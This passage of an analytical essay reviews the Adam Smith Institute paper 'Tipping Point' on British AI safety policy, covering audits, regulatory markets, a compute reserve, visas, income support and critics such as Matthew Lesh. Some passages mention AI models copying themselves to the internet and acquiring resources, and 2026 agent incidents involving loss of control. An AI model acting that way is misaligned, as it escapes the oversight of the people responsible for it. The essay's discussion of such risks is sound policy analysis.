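Axiotes and Bolland wanted monitoring to be "unobtrusive" but auditors to have "unfettered" access, a contradiction that regulatory markets might still have eased. Clark and Hadfield argued that companies share data more readily with a private body bound by contract than with a government that might misuse it. Inspections by such a body would be just as thorough without the state carrying them out. Axiotes and Bolland left the contradiction unresolved because they placed the monitoring in a government taskforce and never connected their chapter on audits with their chapter on regulatory markets.

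### What American legislators made of the idea

Several American states have since adopted parts of the scheme. California's Senate Bill 813 originally had the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model caused harm, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a version without that protection on 9 September 2026, according to the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The law gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to work out how it will choose and regulate "independent verification organizations". The framework is voluntary, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney. From 2029 a companion law will bar unregistered auditors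 from checking companies' compliance with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported both measures, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, feared that they would fragment regulation.

Illinois went further in July 2026 by making annual independent audits mandatory for major developers of advanced AI, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The auditors examine a developer's internal controls and its compliance with the law, which includes following its own published safety plan. They do not check whether its models meet a safety outcome set by the state, which a regulatory market would require.

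The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, is closer to the original idea because it would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. The verifiers would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers.

These bills face the old objection too. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises them because developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. It proposes compulsory insurance, so that insurers would lose their own money if they judged a risk badly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests milder remedies, such as a cap on the share of a private regulator's staff who come from the industry. Neither proposal would give the state its own expertise. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) acknowledges that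 successful private regulation may hinder the growth of that expertise, but adds that the threat of government intervention can keep private regulators honest.

Hadfield now recommends regulatory markets together with a compulsory register of the most advanced models. Developers would tell the government in confidence how they had trained and tested a model, and business customers would have to check that it was registered. The government could quickly take a dangerous model off the market by suspending its registration. The register would fit well with *Tipping Point* because it would apply to foreign companies that sold their models in Britain, wherever they had trained them.

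### The British Compute Reserve

The paper's largest spending proposal is a British Compute Reserve. Axiotes and Bolland wanted the government to spend £1 billion over five years, and up to £10 billion if there was enough demand, reserving time on specialised chips in cloud companies' data centres. Cloud companies charge less to customers who commit in advance, and Axiotes and Bolland expected a discount of at least 70 per cent. At 70 per cent, £1 billion would buy computing with a list price of about £3.3 billion.

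The Cabinet Office would resell the time to other departments at the reduced price. Critical government work, safety research and national security would come first, and non-profits working on AI safety would receive the largest subsidies. Private companies might buy what was left in later rounds.

The government's savings would depend on how much of the reserved capacity it used. It would pay for reserved time whether or not anybody used it, so with a 70 per cent discount the reserve would lose money if less than 30 per cent of it were in use. Prices may also fall. If the list price of a given amount of computing halved every two years, it would drop below the reserved price about three and a half years into a five-year contract. Axiotes and Bolland proposed buying in instalments, which would limit this loss. They also suggested selling surplus time to companies, but the government would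 be most likely to have a surplus when computing was cheap and companies did not need it.

They gave no source for the 70 per cent discount. It is hard to reconcile with their remark that most suppliers reportedly could not provide these chips at scale in the UK, since a seller with too few chips has little reason to cut the price that much.

To show how much computing AI now needs, Axiotes and Bolland compared GPT-4 with AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo took 1.9 million petaFLOPs to train, and GPT-4 took 22 billion. A petaFLOP here means a thousand million million calculations, although the paper mistakenly defines it as a speed. They gave the ratio as 1,158, but it is about 11,600. The error weakened their own case by understating the growth in demand tenfold.

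Another of their figures overstates how fast compute grew. They wrote that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. Growth that large takes just over five years at that rate, so the figure can only describe the period up to about 2017. The corrected ratio between AlphaGo and GPT-4 implies that compute doubled roughly every six months.

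A public purchase of this size is hard to reconcile with small government. Axiotes and Bolland answered that the state is bad at running data centres and should rent from several competing companies. This explains who should own the machines, but not why taxpayers should pay for them. The public-good argument justifies buying computing time for safety research, and buying in bulk for government departments saves money. Neither reason supports the paper's suggestion that the government could later supply computing time to banks that want to keep their data in Britain.

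### A state-built model and prizes for research

Axiotes and Bolland also preferred that the government buy AI models. They doubted that it should develop its own large language model, because private companies would have moved ahead by the time it was ready. They also feared that a public model might crowd out private ones and intensify an international race in which other countries cared less about safety. If ministers built one anyway, Axiotes and Bolland thought it should serve safety researchers and public services.

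The first objection is a good one for a free-market think tank to make. The worry about a race applies equally to its own ambition of making Britain an "AI superpower", since other countries might respond the same way to a private British company at the frontier.

They were more willing for the government to reward research. The Great British AI Prizes would pay for progress on open questions in AI safety, such as how to make a model's decisions transparent. The paper suggests that private donors might provide the initial money, which would spare the taxpayer. But if safety is a public good, donors will tend to give too little, so the paper's own argument implies a need for public funding here.

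### Tax, planning and visas

Much of the remaining programme is what the Institute would have recommended for any industry. Axiotes and Bolland thought the 25 per cent corporation tax rate was too high. They did not propose a specific rate, but pointed to Ireland's 12.5 per cent and suggested that a lower rate might raise revenue by attracting companies. At the Irish rate, taxable profits would have to double to keep revenue the same. The cut would also do little for young AI firms, which, according to the paper, have long product cycles and limited early revenue, and so probably have little profit to tax.

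The case for planning reform is stronger, because researchers need somewhere to live and work. In 2022 companies were looking for 1.2 million square feet of laboratory space in Cambridge and none was available. Axiotes and Bolland proposed building on about 1 per cent of the green belt, the protected land around cities, which they thought could make room for a million more homes. They also wanted "street votes", in which a street's residents agree on what their neighbours may build.

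On immigration, they proposed cutting the fee for the High Potential Individual visa, which admits graduates of selected foreign universities, from £715 to £259. They also proposed expanding the list of eligible universities and counting time spent studying in Britain towards permanent residence. The recommendations published under Axiotes and Bolland's names on the Institute's website also include visa auctions. These do not appear in the chapter on visas, and selling visas to the highest bidder would work against a cut in fees.

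None of these measures favours safety over the race to build more capable systems. In the list of recommendations, planning reform would attract "AI safety researchers", but in the chapter itself it would attract "AI researchers". A tax cut would attract both safety and capabilities companies, and could widen the gap between capabilities and safety research that Axiotes and Bolland deplored. But if more of the largest training runs took place in Britain, British officials could monitor them much more easily.

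### Support for people who lose their jobs

Although Axiotes and Bolland shared Lawson's optimism about new jobs, they accepted that AI might differ from earlier inventions because it competes with people at mental as well as physical work. They asked for a government study of two kinds of income support and for trials of both. A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount. A negative income tax pays people part of the difference between their earnings and a set threshold. With a threshold of £16,000 and a rate of 50 per cent, for example, somebody with no earnings would receive £8,000, and somebody earning £10,000 would receive £3,000.

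They wanted large local trials of the negative income tax and a smaller one of basic income. The only British trial of basic income they knew of, announced in June 2023, was to have 30 participants. They suggested unemployment of around 10 per cent as a rough trigger for introducing a negative income tax, but admitted the figure was arbitrary.

Bigger trials would show how people respond to the payments while jobs are still available, but they would reveal much less about a world in which AI does most work better than people. In that world, many people would earn nothing, and the negative income tax would pay each of them the full amount, as a basic income would. With few wages left to tax, much of the money would probably have to come from company profits, which Axiotes and Bolland wanted to tax less.

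## How the commentary was received

Few people responded publicly to Axiotes's commentary. The only direct evidence of how it was received comes from notices that name him or his work. Other free-market writers' arguments from the time show which objections his readers were likely to have, whether or not those writers had read him. His own later use of the paper as a credential shows how far the Institute's name helped him with potential funders.

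### Notices of Axiotes's work

GeoConnexion, which covers mapping and location technology, printed Axiotes's "nuclear blast" remark in a short article about chatbots. The writer described the Institute as "yet to be convinced" of the measures meant to make Britain an "AI Superpower", then turned to misinformation and doubted that new rules would help people tell real content from fake. Axiotes was worried about a much larger danger, but the writer didn't explain what it was. By September, he and Bolland were themselves recommending that Britain become an AI superpower.

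Smart Thinking, a website that lists think-tank publications, included the paper by Axiotes and Bolland. The listing calls the paper "groundbreaking", but it copies that description word for word from the summary on the Institute's own website. It adds four of the paper's proposals: private compute markets, visas, monitoring schemes and regulatory markets. It leaves out the compulsory audits and the international agency, which free-market readers would probably have found hardest to accept.

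*Tipping Point* cites Axiotes's blog post for its definition of an existential risk, but no other citation of the post has been found. Web searches for reviews, press coverage, replies, forum discussions and mentions in Parliament found nothing more about the paper, though newspaper archives may hold something. What readers thought of it is unknown, and officials don't always credit think tanks for the ideas they borrow. The paper came out five weeks before the Bletchley Park summit, when ministers and AI companies were making plenty of news about AI risk.

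### Matthew Lesh's case against the doomsayers

Matthew Lesh was close to the audience that Axiotes and Bolland had to persuade. He was the Institute's Head of Research until January 2022, when he moved to the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), another free-market think tank. He was still a fellow of the Adam Smith Institute in 2023, according to a speaker's profile, Battle of Ideas' *Matthew Lesh*. He did not mention Axiotes in the two pieces described here, and he wrote the first about four months before *Tipping Point* appeared.

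The first piece was Lesh's article for the newspaper *City A.M.*, *Let's be honest, we shouldn't take those predicting the AI doomsday too seriously*. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had just signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lesh replied that there was no plausible scenario in which a computer system ended humanity, and that governments should not base policy on science-fiction films. Lesh added that AI was already useful, citing a dog's blood condition that ChatGPT had identified and vets had missed, and a study that rated ChatGPT's written medical advice above that of doctors.

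He then attacked Microsoft's licensing plan, under which developers would notify the authorities before building advanced models, assess the risks, have the models tested inside and outside the company, and monitor them. He expected the plan to delay products like ChatGPT by months or years and to protect the largest companies, which would become friendly with their regulators while smaller rivals struggled with the costs.

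Lesh also opposed a pause because he thought development would move underground or to China and Russia. He said Elon Musk wanted to stop "all AI development" for six months, although Musk's letter was narrower. Lesh still asked governments to enforce existing laws, expected developers to build in safety features and govern themselves, and praised the White Paper.

On 26 October 2023, a month after *Tipping Point* came out, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak warned in a speech that humanity could lose control of superintelligence. In the Institute of Economic Affairs' *AI overregulation risks human progress* (2023), Lesh praised Sunak for not rushing to regulate but objected to "fear mongering". He said safety measures would be necessary "to tackle specific problems as they arise".

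Mark Littlewood, then head of the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), predicted in *The Times* that Britain would begin with fairly balanced rules for AI and then tighten them through a "ratchet effect", according to the IEA's *The UK risks leading the world in overregulating tech*. He wasn't writing about *Tipping Point*, but his prediction exposes a weakness in it. Because the paper sets no threshold for audits or advance approval, later ministers could gradually extend both to ordinary start-ups. The prediction had not come true for the most capable models by late 2026, but Britain still had no law specific to them, so this is little evidence of what would happen once such a law existed.

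### How far *Tipping Point* answers Lesh

Like Lesh, Axiotes and Bolland praised the White Paper and thought the European Union had gone too far. They expected at least as much from the technology as Lesh did, and quoted estimates ranging from a world economy 7 per cent larger to growth of 30 per cent a year.

Lesh considered AI disruptive and open to abuse, but in the same way as the printing press, the Industrial Revolution and the internet, all of which were worth having. Axiotes and Bolland rejected the comparison because a superintelligence might have goals of its own. Bolland had drawn the same distinction in his article that spring, after asking whether a prominent AI doomsayer was just another member of the "anti-growth coalition", Liz Truss's label for her opponents when she was Prime Minister.

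They argued that the danger was "no longer a sci-fi scenario" because existing models could already do basic parts of making money, acquiring resources and copying themselves to the internet. This only partly answers Lesh, since being able to do some steps of a plan is a long way from carrying it out. The evidence is stronger now because the incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026 involved some loss of control. None of those incidents came close to threatening humanity, and the chance of extinction remains a matter of judgement.

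Axiotes and Bolland's best reply concerns Lesh's trust in self-governance. They described a "collective action problem", in which each AI company has a reason to move faster than its competitors and so is reluctant to slow down even slightly for safety. They thought companies should test their own models, but that this would not be enough on its own.

People who believe in markets have reason to take this seriously. Competition usually works well because a firm that neglects its customers loses them. But an AI firm may lose customers if it delays a model to make it safer, and it can replace an engineer who resigns in protest. The harm would fall mostly on outsiders, perhaps years later, and experts disagree about whether it will happen. Private bargaining and ordinary lawsuits are therefore unlikely to correct the incentive.

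Some evidence suggests that competition has had this effect. Bolland noted with approval that OpenAI held GPT-4 back for more than six months while it and outside auditors checked the model. Two years later, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving new models days of safety testing instead of months. Axiotes mentioned the story in an April 2025 update to *Geoffrey Hinton & Yoshua Bengio Interviews Secured, Funding Still Needed*, the Manifund fundraising page for a documentary he was producing.

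#### Delay and the cost to smaller firms

Microsoft's plan closely resembles the one in *Tipping Point*, so Lesh's complaint about licensing also applies to the paper, even though his complaint came first. Axiotes and Bolland could reply that they would regulate only the largest and riskiest training runs. But those could easily include the training of a successor to ChatGPT, the kind of product Lesh did not want to wait for. If AI is as valuable as they hoped, each month of delay would mean forgoing large benefits.

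The case for audits depends on choosing models for which the delay is worthwhile. Suppose a very powerful system would bring the same benefit every year for fifty years. A six-month delay would lose about 1 per cent of the total benefit, so it would be worth accepting if it cut the chance of losing everything by one percentage point. Delaying a chatbot that has no realistic chance of causing a catastrophe would bring no such reduction in risk.

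Axiotes and Bolland had a better answer on small firms, most of which would not face the audits and would get easier access to large models. A company that can pay for one of the largest training runs can probably also pay to have the resulting model tested. Axiotes and Bolland did less to address Lesh's fear that big companies would become too friendly with regulators. They cited Sam Altman's request for licensing to support their case, whereas Lesh would have asked what OpenAI stood to gain from it. Axiotes had even encouraged such relationships on the Effective Altruism Forum, to put companies in a better position to make safety-based requests of government.

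#### Rival countries

Lesh thought that China and Russia would benefit if Western governments held AI back. Bolland similarly argued that a country that regulates alone may fall behind, but he concluded that countries should regulate together. He added that it would make no difference whether a misaligned system came from Britain, America or China.

Bolland compared the situation to the race for the atomic bomb. Some scientists in the American project had worried that the explosion might set off a chain reaction that destroyed the world. Their calculations indicated that it would not, but Bolland thought the Americans had accepted the risk of a mistake only because they feared Germany would get the bomb first, when Germany had in fact given up. He concluded that governments should use intelligence work and worldwide figures on AI chip sales and data set sizes to find out how far their rivals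 have got.

This is a good reason to gather information, but it doesn't show that rivals would agree to anything. Lesh's prediction that development would move underground is also doubtful for the largest models, whose chips an inspectorate could track. It is more plausible for smaller models, which *Tipping Point* would mostly have left alone. Bolland's article is evidence of the thinking behind the paper, but it isn't independent support for it.

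#### Waiting for problems to arise

Lesh's principle of tackling problems "as they arise" meets the same objection as Lawson's permissionless innovation, since nobody could respond after an existential catastrophe.

The testing scheme in *Tipping Point* might still have satisfied both sides. If an auditor finds that an unreleased model can break into a bank's computers, a specific problem has arisen, and the developer can deal with it before anyone loses money. Lesh could have accepted such testing without believing in doomsday, but not a rule requiring advance approval, which would make developers wait before they had a model to test.

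In October 2023, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a worldwide limit on the compute used to train any AI system, an international consortium to put advanced AI under democratic oversight, and a requirement for safety evaluations showing that risks were below an acceptable level. Axiotes and Bolland would have let a developer train a model of any size if it got permission. Andrea Miotti worked for the campaign group Control AI and for Conjecture, which by then also employed Axiotes. *Taking control* shows that some of his new colleagues thought much stronger measures were necessary, though it wasn't a reply to *Tipping Point*.

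### The paper as a credential

Axiotes later moved from policy papers to film. After Conjecture he spent time at Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, and he is now executive producer of *Making God*, a documentary for the general public about the race to build artificial general intelligence. By March 2026 he and its director, Mike Narouei, had raised or secured about $1.6 million. In late November Axiotes wrote that the film was in its final stages and would be finished in early 2027. He had submitted it to several major festivals but had no streaming sale to announce.

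Axiotes lists *Tipping Point* among his qualifications on the film's fundraising page and describes it as the "centre-right" Institute's first AI safety policy paper. The description is fair, since Lawson's earlier paper was mainly about jobs and growth. The description probably also helps show donors that he can speak to conservatives.

One donor, who offered to match the next $45,000 in donations, praised the director's work and added that the Adam Smith Institute and Control AI "have high standards". The Control AI connection is through Narouei, its former creative director. The donor was commenting on the Institute's general reputation and gave no sign of having read *Tipping Point*. The donor's identity is also unclear, because an earlier copy of the Manifund page shows the same comment under a different name.

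Other supporters mostly wrote about the need to inform the public, or about having worked with the two men. The most detailed criticism came from Michaël Trazzi, who had made a documentary about a Californian AI bill. He questioned the budget, the choice of interviewees and Narouei's film credits, and asked how much of the money had gone to the team, but he did not ask about the policy paper.
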